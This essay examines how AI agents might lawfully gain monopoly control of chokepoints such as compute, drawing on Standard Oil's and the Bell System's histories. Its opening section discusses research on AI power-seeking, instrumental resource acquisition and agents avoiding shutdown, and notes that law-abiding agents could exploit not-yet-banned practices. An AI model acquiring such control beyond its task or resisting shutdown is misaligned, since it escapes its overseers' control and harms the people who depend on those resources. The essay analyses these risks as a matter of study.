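# Lawful monopoly and chokepoint control: what business history suggests about AI agents acquiring resources

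## How control can be gained without breaking a rule

A firm has monopoly power when it can control prices or exclude competitors in a market. Many of the best-known monopolies grew largely through purchases, contracts and investments that were legal at the time. AI agents can use the same means. These are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps and can act for someone, for example by buying, selling and signing contracts. Much of the worry about them is that they will deceive people, steal or break into computers. But what stops an agent that may not lie, steal, use violence or break the law from buying control of something everyone else needs?

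A chokepoint is a resource or passage that others need and cannot easily replace or go around. For AI, the obvious candidates are compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI systems), electricity, data and skilled people. American law does very little to stop a firm from gaining control of a chokepoint by making a better product, and rather more to stop it from shutting rivals out. The line between the two has moved over time, and courts often draw it years after the firm has acted.

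### Why almost any goal calls for resources

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that remain unless someone explicitly counteracts them. One of these is to acquire resources. Most goals take energy, matter and computing time, and more of these usually means a better result. An agent that picks whichever action best serves its goal will therefore tend to acquire resources, unless the goal itself gives it a reason not to. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, used the example of a robot built only to win chess games. It would still benefit from more computers, and from money for chess books and tutors. It would also do better to get them early, since it could then use them for longer and keep others from using them.

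Omohundro expected resource-seeking AI systems to take resources that other people already hold "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". Excluding the crimes leaves trade and whatever forms of domination the law allows. He proposed building the systems with cooperative goals and setting up laws and enforcement like those that restrain people.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the point under the name instrumental convergence. Some means are useful for a very wide range of final goals, so many different agents will probably pursue them. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence* a factory AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible ends by converting the Earth into paperclips. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, turned that story into an economic model. Line people up by strength, from 0 to 1, and let f(s) be the resources of the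 person at strength s. The AI starts with nothing. It can acquire strength y at a cost c(y), and then takes the holdings of everyone weaker, which leaves it with

∫₀ʸ f(s) ds − c(y).

If f(s) is larger than the extra cost c′(s) at every point on the line, and the AI can cover the cost of each step with what it took in earlier ones, it gains from every step and stops only when it has everything. Gans's own conclusion is more reassuring. If an AI can gain power only by building a second AI that specialises in power, it may decline to, because it could not control the second AI either.

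Gans counts new ways of trading among the routes to strength, but the model leaves out the price a lawful buyer has to pay. If sellers charge what a thing is worth to them, buying it is profitable only if the buyer can get more out of it than they could. The buyer may be more efficient, or it may want a monopoly. A town's whole water supply can be worth more to one owner than the separate wells were to twenty, because the one owner can set the price.

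### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the resource argument proves less than its users suppose. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, pulls apart three claims:

- Goal realization: certain things, such as power, would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals.
- Goal pursuit: a wide range of agents would probably pursue those things.
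- Catastrophic goal pursuit: they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

The first claim does not imply the second, because agents have several goals at once. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, which is much stronger than the second.

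Several researchers have tried to address this gap with mathematics. In the best-known attempt, from 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues modelled an agent that moves between states, each with its own reward. They defined a state's power as how well the agent can expect to do from there, averaged over the rewards it might have. They proved that if the futures open from one state include a relabelled copy of the futures open from another, the first state has at least as much power under most ways of reassigning the rewards. A switched-off agent has only one future, so most reassignments favour staying on. They also conjectured that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

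Thorstad has three replies. First, the theorem concerns keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and it takes a further argument to show that agents would disempower anybody. Second, the threat looks easy to fix. If we replace the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent only counts sheep, the same theorem implies that most agents will go there and stay. If a clever agent would see through the trick, then counting options isn't a good guide to its behaviour. Third, what an agent would do under most reshufflings of its values is weak evidence of what it will do with the values it has. For example, one can describe a version of Thorstad who enjoys robbing old ladies, but his upbringing was unlikely to produce that person.

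An older model, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, deals directly with resources. Their agent takes a region's resources whenever the gain elsewhere outweighs its concern for that region. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, accepts this result and finds it unsurprising. The outcome for people depends on how much weight the agent gives to the region where they live, and nothing in the model implies that designers would set that weight low.

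Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of what Thorstad attacks. He treats an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider set of outcomes, or of odds over outcomes. He proves that, on several precise versions of this idea, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely than not to take the more powerful position. But no such ranking covers every choice, because an agent that is happy with most outcomes wants protection against the few bad ones, while an agent that is hard to please wants better odds of the few good ones, and neither kind of power is simply greater than the other. Tarsney concludes that the tendency helps most in predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It may be of little help in a crowded world, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things the agent values.

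Thorstad makes a strong case against the idea that AI agents will take over the world by default, but his case is much weaker against the more modest claim that they will acquire resources lawfully. His scruples about robbing a bank don't extend to earning a salary, and he writes that he very much hopes to be paid every month. Buying a warehouse or signing a supply contract wouldn't violate any of the scruples he lists. We also don't need a theorem to expect a commercial agent to seek money, since its owner will have told it to make some. How far it would go is uncertain, and experiments will probably settle that better than proofs.

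### Why firms are the comparison

AI agents have only a short record as buyers and own nothing, but firms have a long record of buying and owning, and they resemble AI agents in the ways that matter here. Kuipers (2012), a computer scientist, argued in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* that corporations already fit the textbook definition of an intelligent agent because they have goals, make plans and use resources to carry them out. They can own property, sign contracts and sue, and they have no fixed lifespan, so their wealth can compound for longer than any person's. Kuipers thought the risk of a robot takeover was very small and worried more about corporations. Society relies largely on shame to restrain people who trample on others without breaking the law, but corporations cannot feel shame, and some treat legal penalties as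 a cost of doing business.

Corporations differ from AI agents in at least one important way, so business history may understate how fast an agent could acquire resources. A corporation consists of people, any of whom can object, resign or testify against it, and large corporations decide slowly. An AI agent that runs a purchasing programme by itself has no colleagues who might object or resign, or testify against it.

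### The methods, in a town with ten flour mills

A town with a few bakeries and ten flour mills can illustrate most of the methods. One bakery pays $1,000 a day for its ovens, however much it bakes, plus $1 of flour and labour for each loaf. Each loaf therefore costs $3 to make if the bakery makes 500 a day, but only $1.50 if it makes 2,000. This fall in cost per loaf as output grows is an example of **economies of scale**, and it lets the bakery undercut every smaller rival while its customers pay less than before.

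Next the bakery buys a mill. Owning successive stages of production is called **vertical integration**, and it may also save money. Then the bakery signs **exclusive contracts** with seven more mills, which agree to sell flour to no other bakery in return for a slightly better price. Eight of the ten mills are now closed to its competitors. Economists call this **foreclosure**, which means cutting rivals off from a substantial share of the suppliers, customers or distributors they need. The other bakeries bid against each other for flour from the last two mills, and their flour costs rise from 40 to 70 cents a loaf. **Raising rivals' costs** lets the first bakery charge more without losing customers, even though its bread hasn't changed. The mill owners have no complaint, since they all signed freely and benefited.

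A messaging service, unlike bread, has **network effects**, meaning that it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Ten users can form 45 pairs and a hundred can form 4,950, so a newcomer with ten users has little to offer even if its software is better. A lead in users can grow into control without any contracts.

The bakery's big ovens and the messaging service's many users attract customers by making the product cheaper or more useful. The contracts with the mills keep flour from competitors. Lawyers call such conduct exclusionary because it keeps rivals out by means other than a better or cheaper product. Most real cases are harder to classify, because an exclusive contract can also secure a steady supply and a merger can also cut costs.

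### What American law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the oldest federal antitrust law, outlaws "every contract, combination, or conspiracy in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would forbid most commerce, so the Supreme Court long ago limited it to unreasonable restraints. For example, the FTC (the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces these laws alongside the Justice Department) explains in a guide that two people who form a partnership restrain trade in a sense, but may well do so lawfully. Section 1 also applies only to agreements, so a court could ask whether the bakery's contracts with the mills were unreasonable, but the section doesn't cover the bakery's own decision to build bigger ovens.

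Section 2 also applies to a firm acting alone, making it a crime to "monopolize, or attempt to monopolize" any part of trade among the states. The current text, in Justia's *Monopolizing trade a felony; penalty* (2023), sets a maximum fine of $100 million for a corporation and $1 million for an individual, who can also be imprisoned for up to ten years. The maximum fine was $5,000 until 1955, and the offence was a misdemeanour until 1974, according to the amendment notes in Justia's *Monopolizing trade a felony; penalty* (2020).

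The statute does not define "monopolize", so the courts supplied the working test, above all in *United States v. Grinnell Corp.* (1966, reproduced on FindLaw). Grinnell made fire sprinklers and controlled three companies that ran central alarm stations, which were staffed day and night to receive signals from detectors in customers' buildings. Together the three had over 87% of the national insurer-accredited business. The largest, ADT, had bought 27 other companies. Agreements dating from 1906 and 1907 had divided territories and services among the firms. ADT cut its rates where it met competition and raised them where it had none, threatened retaliation against firms that considered entering the market, and held customers to five-year contracts. Several of these steps would look ordinary on their own, but the Court considered them together and upheld the order that Grinnell give up all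 three companies.

It also set out the two elements of the offence. A firm must have monopoly power in the relevant market, and it must have acquired or kept that power wilfully, rather than through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". *Monopolization and Related Offenses*, a text for antitrust lawyers, describes the second element as the use of exclusionary conduct. A firm can therefore end up with an entire market without committing an offence. The Congressional Research Service (2005), which advises Congress, states that American antitrust law has no concept of "no fault" monopolization. A monopolist that won its position by skill or luck may keep it, subject to any duty to share a facility.

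Mergers fall under section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914, which forbids buying another company's shares or assets where the effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly" (quoted in Applied Antitrust's *Introduction to Substance and Process*). The words "may be" mean that the government need not wait until a monopoly exists, and the Department of Justice describes the section as a way to stop anticompetitive tendencies "in their incipiency". Of the three provisions, this one is best suited to acting in time, but it covers only acquisitions, and a firm can also gain control of a chokepoint by growing or by signing contracts.

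European Union law has a different offence, which *Single-Firm Conduct* calls "abuse of dominance". It can cover unfair prices charged by a firm that is already dominant, whereas section 2 covers only how a firm gets or keeps its monopoly.

### Whose property, and lawful when

AI agents are not legal persons today, so they cannot own property or be sued, although some writers propose to give them legal standing. The person or company an agent acts for owns what it buys, must honour the contracts it signs and answers for any violation. That owner would also be the "person" who monopolizes under section 2. But an owner who leaves every purchase, price and contract to the agent has handed over most of the control while keeping legal title. It is also unclear how a court would apply the word "willful" in *Grinnell* if the agent drew up the plan and no employee understood that it would lead to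 a monopoly.

From here on, "lawful" describes a purchase or contract that broke no rule in force when it was made, even if a legislature later banned the practice. The Sherman Act did not exist until July 1890, and several practices that helped to build monopolies became illegal only after they had worked. An AI agent instructed to obey the law could use any practice that legislators have not yet thought to forbid.

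Conduct can also be unlawful even if it goes unpunished for decades. The alarm companies began dividing up their territories in 1906, sixteen years after Congress outlawed agreements in restraint of trade, but the government did not sue until 1961.

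## Standard Oil: refining scale, railway rebates and pipelines

Standard Oil refined crude oil into kerosene, the main lamp fuel of the late nineteenth century. When John D. Rockefeller and four partners founded the company in Cleveland, Ohio, in 1870, they had about a tenth of American refining. By 1879, Standard and its allies had 90 to 95%. Both figures come from trial testimony that McGee reviewed in *Predatory Price Cutting* (1958). He warned that it is unclear what the 1879 figure measures, since it includes firms that were only "in harmony" with Standard.

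Like the bakery in the flour-mill example, Standard had low costs, integrated vertically and raised its rivals' costs, chiefly the cost of transport. It also bought most of its rivals, which the bakery did not do.

### Cheap refining in Cleveland

The journalist Ida Tarbell wrote the most influential attack on Standard Oil but gave Rockefeller full credit as a manager. Tarbell (1904), in *The Rise of the Standard Oil Company*, described how he bought oil directly at the wells, made his own barrels and sold the residue that other refiners let run into the ground. Her later chapter *The Legitimate Greatness of the Standard Oil Company*, now online at The Observatory, praised the siting of the company's plants and its range of by-products.

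Even refiners with low costs were under pressure, because almost anyone could enter the business. By the early 1870s the country's refineries could process three times as much crude as the wells produced. The export price Rockefeller received fell from 58¾ cents a gallon in 1865 to 26⅜ cents in 1870. His margin over the cost of crude, which had to cover transport, manufacture, barrels, marketing and profit, fell from 43 cents to 17⅛. At that margin, saving a cent or two a gallon on transport gave a refiner a real advantage.

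Rockefeller got his saving from railway **rebates**, which are discounts that a railway pays back on a customer's own freight. J. H. Devereux, who became vice-president of the Lake Shore Railroad in 1868, later swore that he gave Rockefeller's firm a rebate because the rival Pennsylvania Railroad was trying to draw refining away from Cleveland. Other refiners got rebates too. Alexander, Scofield and Company complained to another railway and got back 15 of the 40 cents it paid to bring in each barrel of crude, but it never got a lower rate on its shipments east. The railway told the company it could have Standard's rate when it shipped as much oil as Standard.

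### The South Improvement contract

In late 1871 a group of refiners, Rockefeller among them, bought the charter of the dormant South Improvement Company and used it to bargain with the three railway systems that carried oil to the Atlantic coast. The House of Representatives' *Proceedings in Relation to Trusts* reproduces the contract with the Pennsylvania Railroad, dated 18 January 1872. The contract set high public rates and gave the company a rebate on its own oil. For every barrel a competitor shipped, the railway would also pay the company a **drawback** equal to the rebate.

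Suppose no oil is lost in refining, so a Cleveland refiner who brings in a barrel of crude sends a barrel of refined oil to New York.

| Per barrel | Public rate | Rebate or drawback | Rate after rebate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crude, oil fields to Cleveland | $0.80 | $0.40 | $0.40 |
| Refined oil, Cleveland to New York | $2.00 | $0.50 | $1.50 |
| Both journeys | $2.80 | $0.90 | $1.90 |

An outsider pays $2.80 a barrel and a member pays $1.90. The railway then passes 90 cents of the outsider's payment to the company as a drawback and keeps $1.90, the same as it earns on a member's barrel. If outsiders ship r barrels for each barrel the company ships, the company's net freight cost is 1.90 − 0.90r dollars per barrel, and its advantage over an outsider is 0.90(1 + r) dollars. With equal shipments the advantage is $1.80, or 4 cents a gallon on a 45-gallon barrel, which is nearly a quarter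 of Rockefeller's 1870 margin. Once r passed about 2.1, the drawbacks would have covered the company's whole freight bill.

The railway also promised to send the company daily copies of every waybill, showing the shipper's name, the quantity and the destination. It would raise or lower its rates to protect the company from competition "as far as it legally may". Anyone else who shipped an equal amount with equal facilities could get the same rebates, but an independent refiner had little hope of meeting that condition. In return, the company would end the railways' rate war by dividing the oil traffic among them, with 45% going to the Pennsylvania and 27.5% each to the Erie and the New York Central.

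Most of this required no lie, but the promoters told the railways at least one, that they represented most of the refining industry. According to Tarbell, the stockholders had a daily capacity of at most 4,600 barrels, out of about 45,000 nationally. The promoters also made refiners pledge secrecy before explaining the plan. An AI agent that may not deceive could have kept the plan secret, but it would have had to negotiate with the railways on the basis of its actual share of refining capacity.

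The secret lasted until 26 February 1872, when clerks at the Lake Shore railway mistakenly put the new rates into force and freight charges nearly doubled. The oil producers stopped supplying the company's members, and the railways cancelled the contracts within weeks. Rockefeller kept getting rebates, as Tarbell recounts in The Observatory's *The Oil War of 1872*.

### Twenty-one refineries in three months

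By then Rockefeller had bought most of his local competitors. Tarbell counted at least 21 of Cleveland's 26 refineries that sold to him in about three months. Standard's capacity rose from 1,500 barrels a day to 10,000, more than a fifth of the national total. Rockefeller offered each owner cash or Standard stock and recommended the stock, which turned out to be a very good investment.

Several sellers described the offer as a threat. Mr. Alexander, whose firm had complained about rates, told a congressional committee in 1872 that his partners had valued their works at $150,000 but sold for about $65,000, because otherwise "we should be crushed out". Robert Hanna swore that Rockefeller told him he could not compete and would be crushed if he refused to sell. Hanna's firm had bought its refinery for $75,000 and sold it for $45,000. At the trial more than thirty years later, Rockefeller said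 the mergers had come about naturally among neighbours who could all see there was too much refining capacity.

There was too much capacity, and sellers tend to value their property generously, so the low prices alone don't prove coercion. There is stronger evidence of the threat, since Alexander testified to it within months of the sale and Rockefeller's own brother Frank told the same story in 1876. Standard's lawyers answered that no oil moved under the South Improvement contract and that some purchases began in 1871, before anyone had signed it. Crane (2012), in *Were Standard Oil's Railroad Rebates and Drawbacks Cost Justified?*, replies that the parties had settled the terms by late 1871, and that Rockefeller needed only the prospect of the contract to persuade his rivals.

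### Pipelines, the trust and New Jersey

Standard Oil expanded from refining into the gathering pipelines that collected crude from the wells, then into trunk lines to the East Coast ports, and later into drilling and retail sales (Priest 2012, *Rethinking the Economic Basis of the Standard Oil Refining Monopoly*). The pipelines were a chokepoint in the strict sense, because a refiner at the far end had no cheap substitute for them.

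In 1876 the Cleveland refining firm Scofield, Shurmer and Teagle agreed with Standard to refine no more than 85,000 barrels a year. Tarbell reports in *The War on the Rebate*, a chapter available online at The Observatory, that the firm's profit rose from 34 cents a barrel to $2.52 in the first year, thanks to Standard's freight rates and the higher prices that came from restricting output. The firm then began to exceed its quota, and Standard, which by then controlled Cleveland's crude supply through its pipelines, cut the firm off. The firm claimed that Standard had already been charging it 20 cents a barrel for pumping that cost about 12. Standard also asked a court to enforce the quota, but the firm replied that the agreement restrained trade and was void, and went on refining as much as it could sell.

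By the early 1880s Standard was a cluster of companies in several states. In 1882 the owners placed their shares with nine trustees, who ran the companies as one business and issued certificates that paid dividends. This was the original "trust", from which antitrust law takes its name. Ohio's highest court ruled against the arrangement in 1892, and the trustees slowly began to dissolve it. Tarbell's last chapter, The Observatory's *Conclusion*, notes that 477,881 trust shares were uncancelled at the end of 1892 and that the number was the same four years later. In 1899 the owners exchanged their shares for stock in the Standard Oil Company of New Jersey, a holding company (one that exists mainly to own other companies), and the same people kept control through both changes of legal form.

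### Did Standard undersell its rivals or buy them?

In the popular account, Standard won by **predatory pricing**, selling below cost until competitors failed and then raising prices. Tarbell supported this account with testimony from state investigations and with letters from oil dealers. In one letter, Standard's agents in Portland threatened dealers in South Bend, Washington, that the next carload of a competitor's oil would have to sell at half its cost. The government alleged predatory pricing in more than a hundred local markets. Leslie (2012), in *Revisiting the Revisionist History of Standard Oil*, says the Supreme Court found Standard guilty of it in 1911. But the words he quotes, "local price cutting at the points where necessary to suppress competition", come from the Court's summary of the government's charges, so the judgment supports the claim less than he suggests.

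McGee thought predatory pricing made little sense. If Standard had 75% of a market and cut its price to a dollar a barrel below cost, it would lose $75 for every 100 barrels sold in that market, while its rivals together would lose $25. The rivals could close and reopen when the price recovered, and even if they went bankrupt, someone could buy their plants cheaply and start again. Buying the rivals at the outset would cost Standard less, because the monopoly profits would begin immediately. Predation also can't explain how a company with a tenth of the market got its first monopoly profits to fund the price cuts.

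He then searched the trial record, which has more than 11,000 pages of testimony and exhibits, and found no case in which Standard had cut prices to force a refiner out or to lower the purchase price of a refinery. Many sellers had done well. David Reighard built three refineries and sold them to Standard. The last two had cost between $200,000 and $250,000 each, and he received $50,000 in cash for them, plus trust certificates with a face value of $1,224,800. When Standard threatened a manager at the Cornplanter refinery with a price war, he answered, "if you cut the market I will cut you for 200 miles around", and nothing came of the threat. Standard acquired 123 refineries in all and dismantled at least 75.

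McGee's study was very influential. The Supreme Court cited it in 1986, in *Matsushita v. Zenith*, for the view that firms rarely attempt predatory pricing, and Leslie shows that plaintiffs generally lost such cases afterwards. Leslie also shows that McGee claimed too much. McGee never compared Standard's prices with its costs, the only way to rule out predation. A former Standard employee testified that a year of price war had forced a dealer in Paris, Illinois, out of business. McGee reported that a current employee denied this, but did not pursue it further. Dalton and Esposito (2007), in *Predatory Price Cutting and Standard Oil*, re-examined the same record and found considerable evidence of predatory pricing.

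McGee's arithmetic also covers only one market at a time, but a price war in one town can frighten dealers in many others. Most of the testimony about price cuts, however, concerned wholesalers and retailers, while the monopoly was in refining. Standard probably sold below cost in some places to defend its position, which it had gained mainly by buying rivals.

If McGee is right, Standard Oil is a more worrying case for anyone relying on rules against unfair tactics. He wrote that, without legal restraints, "anyone can monopolize an industry through mergers and acquisitions" by giving the sellers a share of the coming monopoly profits. The buyer and the sellers all gain, while the customers pay for it and have no say in the deal.

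### Why the railways helped

The purchases still need explaining, since another buyer could have tried to make them. Klein (2012) writes in *The "Hub-and-Spoke" Conspiracy that Created the Standard Oil Monopoly* that preferential railway rates are nearly universally accepted as crucial to Standard's growth in the 1870s. Historians and economists disagree about why the railways granted these rates.

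Granitz and Klein (1996), in *Monopolization by "Raising Rivals' Costs"*, argue that Standard was policing a cartel among the railways, an agreement not to compete with one another. Railways were much harder to build than refineries, so transport was the stage worth monopolizing. But each member of a cartel gains by secretly cutting its price. Suppose the Erie cuts its rate and attracts 50 barrels a day beyond its agreed 275. A large refiner can move 50 of its own barrels from the Erie to the other two railways, so the Erie gains nothing from the cut. Only a refiner with a great deal of oil can do this, which gave the railways a reason to help one refiner grow and to charge the others more. Granitz and Klein's strongest evidence is that Standard's power over prices vanished whenever the railway cartel broke down. Priest calls theirs the dominant theory, but he doesn't think anyone has fully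 explained Standard's success.

The other view is that Standard earned its discounts. The Lake Shore's managers claimed that an oil car in mixed trains took thirty days to make a round trip from Cleveland to New York. They said sixty carloads a day would let them run trains carrying only oil, which would cut the trip to ten days and the railway's investment from $900,000 to $300,000. Standard also supplied its own tank cars and loading equipment and took on the risk of fire.

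Crane examined this defence and answered "yes and no". The savings were real, but nobody has shown that the rebates were proportional to them, and Standard's own lawyers did not rely on that point. When Standard promised to fill sixty cars a day, it could not do so alone and had to pool its oil with other refiners'. It also worked to stop the railways from giving independents a discount, which would have been unnecessary if its advantage came only from lower costs.

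Drawbacks are harder to defend than rebates, since the recipient isn't the one shipping the oil. The New York Central later paid Standard a drawback of 18 cents a barrel plus a tenth of the freight charge, which Standard described as a fee for the use of its warehouses. Crane points out that the freight-based part had nothing to do with warehousing, since an independent's barrel that travelled 400 miles after a day in storage earned Standard more than one that travelled 300 miles after two days. Standard calculated this part on its own nominal freight rate, so a railway that gave an independent a secret discount would still have owed Standard the full amount. Crane suspects that the freight-based part served as a hidden tax on rivals.

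A 2025 reappraisal in *Regulation*, the magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute, defends Standard on nearly every point. It argues that railways had high fixed costs and gave rebates to large shippers of many goods, and that the South Improvement scheme never took effect. It also argues that Tarbell was not a neutral witness, because her brother was treasurer of a competitor, Pure Oil, and she believed that Rockefeller's tank cars had ruined her father's barrel business. These points are relevant, but on predatory pricing the article relies on McGee and ignores Dalton and Esposito. High fixed costs can justify a rebate to a large shipper, but they are a much weaker justification for drawbacks, which were payments on other companies' oil. The cartel account fits the drawbacks better, though some of the rebates were probably ordinary discounts.

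### What was lawful, and when

In 1872 no federal law covered railway rates, mergers or monopolies. State courts applied the common law, which judges develop case by case. They treated railways as common carriers, which had to serve customers without unjust discrimination. Crane thinks this rule at least arguably permitted discounts for volume or lower costs. A railway that granted a discriminatory rebate generally broke the law, but the shipper that accepted it did not. An AI agent negotiating for Standard could therefore have followed every law that applied to Standard while inducing a railway to act illegally.

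Buying a competitor was also lawful. An agreement to limit output was void, so a court would not enforce it, but there was usually no other penalty.

Scofield, Shurmer and Teagle sued the Lake Shore railway in Ohio over its rebates to Standard. From July to November 1881 the firm had paid 70 cents a barrel from Cleveland to Chicago, while Standard paid 35. The state's supreme court found that the two firms shipped in exactly the same way and differed only in yearly volume. It ruled against the railway, holding that a rebate for volume alone was "a discrimination in favour of capital". By the time of the ruling, Standard had dominated refining for several years.

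The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 put rate discrimination under federal law, but it generally imposed no liability on the shippers who benefited. The Elkins Act of 1903 made those shippers liable, thirty-five years after Standard's first rebates, and the Hepburn Act of 1906 tightened the rules again. Standard maintained that its rebates had not been illegal until then.

The Justice Department sued Standard Oil under the 1890 Sherman Act in 1906, won in a federal court in Missouri in 1909, and won again in the Supreme Court on 15 May 1911. The Court's decision, *Standard Oil Co. of New Jersey v. U.S.* (1911), limited the Act to unreasonable restraints of trade. UPI's *Supreme Court decision breaking up Standard Oil* (1911) reported that Justice Harlan was the only dissenter. He agreed that Standard had broken the law but objected to reading the word "unreasonable" into the statute.

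The lower court's decree condemned a combination that the defendants had formed since 1890 and carried out through the 1899 exchange of shares. The Cleveland purchases came before the Sherman Act, so they mattered mainly as evidence of what the owners had intended all along. *Oral Argument of Frank B. Kellogg, on Behalf of the United States* traces the story back to the South Improvement contract, made thirty-nine years before the Supreme Court ruled.

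### A shrinking share, then a break-up

Kellogg told the Court that Standard controlled 85 to 97% of the oil business, but its position in refining had been slipping for a long time. One of its executives put the share at about 75% in 1888. Standard had roughly 80% of refining capacity in 1899 and, according to the Cato article, less than 70% by 1911. These figures don't all measure the same thing, but the fall from the peak is clear.

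The main cause was the discovery of oil in new places. Standard's pipelines ran from the old fields of Pennsylvania and neighbouring states, but in 1901 drillers struck an enormous field at Spindletop, near the Texas coast. The Texas Company, later Texaco, and Gulf Oil built their businesses on Texan crude. By 1908 Gulf had a refinery that could process 41,600 barrels a day, compared with 25,000 to 30,000 at Standard's big plant in Whiting, Indiana. Standard's share of the country's crude production fell from a third in 1898 to a ninth in 1906. Royal Dutch Shell entered the American market after Congress repealed a protective tariff in 1909.

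Smaller competitors multiplied as well. McGee counted 38 independent refineries in 1895 and 123 in 1906. Standard kept buying refineries almost until the end, but others, encouraged by its high prices, built them faster than it could buy them. Meanwhile, gas and electric light were reducing demand for kerosene, and in 1910 gasoline outsold it.

The Court gave Standard six months to dissolve. Standard split into 34 companies, including the future Exxon and Chevron, and every shareholder received a proportional stake in each, so the same people owned companies that were meant to compete. The price of gasoline rose from 9.5 cents a gallon in October 1911 to 17 cents in January 1913. Rockefeller was worth about $300 million when the Court ruled and more than $900 million at the end of 1913. Separate management did bring one benefit. William Burton, a chemist in Indiana, had developed a process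 that more than doubled the gasoline obtainable from a barrel of crude, but headquarters had refused to build it at scale. The Indiana company approved it once it was independent.

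## The Bell System: refused connections and regulated monopoly

The Bell System was the group of companies that ran most of the American telephone network for about a century. Its parent was American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T). Local operating companies ran the exchanges that connected callers in each town, Western Electric made the equipment, and Bell Laboratories did the research. Like Standard Oil, the Bell System bought many of its rivals and controlled a route that others needed. Unlike Standard, which fought the government and lost in 1911, Bell offered to let the government supervise its prices, and it stayed whole until 1984.

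### Seventeen years of patents, then a thousand rivals

Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone in 1876 and an improved version in 1877, and each patent let its owner exclude everyone else for 17 years. Gabel reports in *The Early Competitive Era in Telephone Communication, 1893-1920* that the Bell company's return on investment averaged almost 46% in this period. Service spread slowly, and the number of telephones grew by 6.3% a year from 1885 to 1894. Bell mostly served businesses in large cities. Mueller reports in *Universal Service* (1997) that in 1884 Bell had exchanges in 52 of the country's more than 7,000 towns with under 10,000 people.

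When the patents expired in 1893 and 1894, local investors, merchants and farmers founded their own telephone companies, known as independents. More than a thousand commercial independents founded between 1894 and 1898 were still operating at the 1902 census. By 1904, 60% of towns with at least 5,000 people had two competing exchanges. Bell's average yearly revenue per telephone fell from $88 in 1895 to $43 in 1907, and its return on investment fell to about 8%.

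Gabel estimates that by 1907 the independents owned 3.0 million telephones and Bell owned 3.1 million. Mueller puts the share held by Bell's opponents at only about 37%, because he leaves out independents that had connected their lines to Bell's. His measure better reflects how much competition Bell faced, since a connected independent usually served a place where Bell had no exchange.

### Why neither side would connect

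In 1894 the manager of the independent exchange in Mt. Sterling, Kentucky, offered to build a line to the nearest Bell exchange, so that his customers could call Lexington, about thirty miles away. Bell's head office told its local companies to refuse all such requests from competitors.

The refusal was lawful. Telephone companies were common carriers, like the railways, but the courts held that a carrier's duty to the public did not extend to rival carriers. They relied on an 1886 Supreme Court decision that railways need not give every parcel company the same facilities on their trains. An independent in Waukesha, Wisconsin, tried to get around the rule by subscribing to Bell's long-distance service like any other customer and wiring that line into its own switchboard. When Bell threatened to cut the line off, the independent obtained an injunction, and Bell ended the case by buying the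 company.

Most independents did not want a connection either. One in Norwalk, Ohio, began a legal challenge in 1896, but the other independents in the state persuaded it to withdraw. They had exchanges in 75 small towns, many of which Bell didn't reach, and they feared that a victory would give Bell's customers access to those towns too. Mueller's source is a report by an agent Bell had planted among the independents.

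### Two networks of different sizes

J. W. Gleed, who worked for Bell's company in Missouri and Kansas, explained the stakes to Missouri legislators in 1907. He described a competitor with 1,001 subscribers and a Bell exchange whose subscribers could each call 6,000 other people. The figures below fill in the rest of his example.

| | Small network | Large network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subscribers | 1,001 | 6,001 |
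| People each subscriber can call, unconnected | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| People each subscriber can call, connected | 7,001 | 7,001 |
| Increase from connecting | 7 times as many | 17% more |

Suppose being able to call any one person is worth one cent a year to a customer. If the networks aren't connected, the large network's service is worth $60 a year and the small network's is worth $10. The small company has to charge $50 less to win a customer, even if its equipment and staff are just as good. If the networks are connected, both services are worth about $70, and the companies have to compete on price and quality. Connecting would add $10 to the value of the large company's service but eliminate its $50 advantage over its rival.

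More generally, if the smaller network has m subscribers, the larger has n, and each contact is worth v, the larger network's advantage is v(n − m) while they are separate and zero once they connect. A network effect therefore favours the larger firm only if it can keep the smaller firm's customers off its network. Gleed thought that a compulsory connection would take something his company had paid to build. His complaint is reasonable, because the small company would have multiplied the value of its service by seven without spending anything.

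Some contacts were more valuable than others, which the example ignores. About 95% of calls went to places within fifty miles, so a farmer had more use for a connection to the nearest market town than to New York. One independent in Ohio signed up the farms around Massillon and used its control of those lines to win customers in the town. People who needed both networks paid for two telephones. In Indianapolis, a business paid $72 a year in 1898 to reach 2,286 other subscribers. After a competitor arrived, a business with both telephones paid $94 a year to reach 21,000.

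### Vail's offer

In 1907 a group of bankers took control of AT&T and brought back a former manager, Theodore Vail, as president. His slogan was "One System, One Policy, Universal Service". Vail stopped trying to outbuild the independents and began to use connections more selectively.

Bell now let noncompeting independents join its network on easier terms, but competing independents still could not join, with rare exceptions. The share of noncompeting independents' telephones connected to Bell rose from 25% at the start of 1907 to 89% seven years later. Each company that joined made Bell's network larger and left the remaining competitors' customers with fewer people to call.

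The United States Telephone Company, a long-distance independent in Ohio, had tried to prevent such defections with 99-year exclusive contracts. Sixteen local companies in Ohio and Indiana broke their contracts and connected to Bell in 1908, and the courts did not stop them. Bell then cut its long-distance rates in parts of Ohio, after one of its managers calculated that halving them would hurt the independent much more than it hurt Bell. Bell's traffic there rose 53%, and its revenue fell only 12%. The owners of the United States Telephone Company sold out, and the firm ended up with J.P. Morgan & Co., part of the banking group that controlled AT&T.

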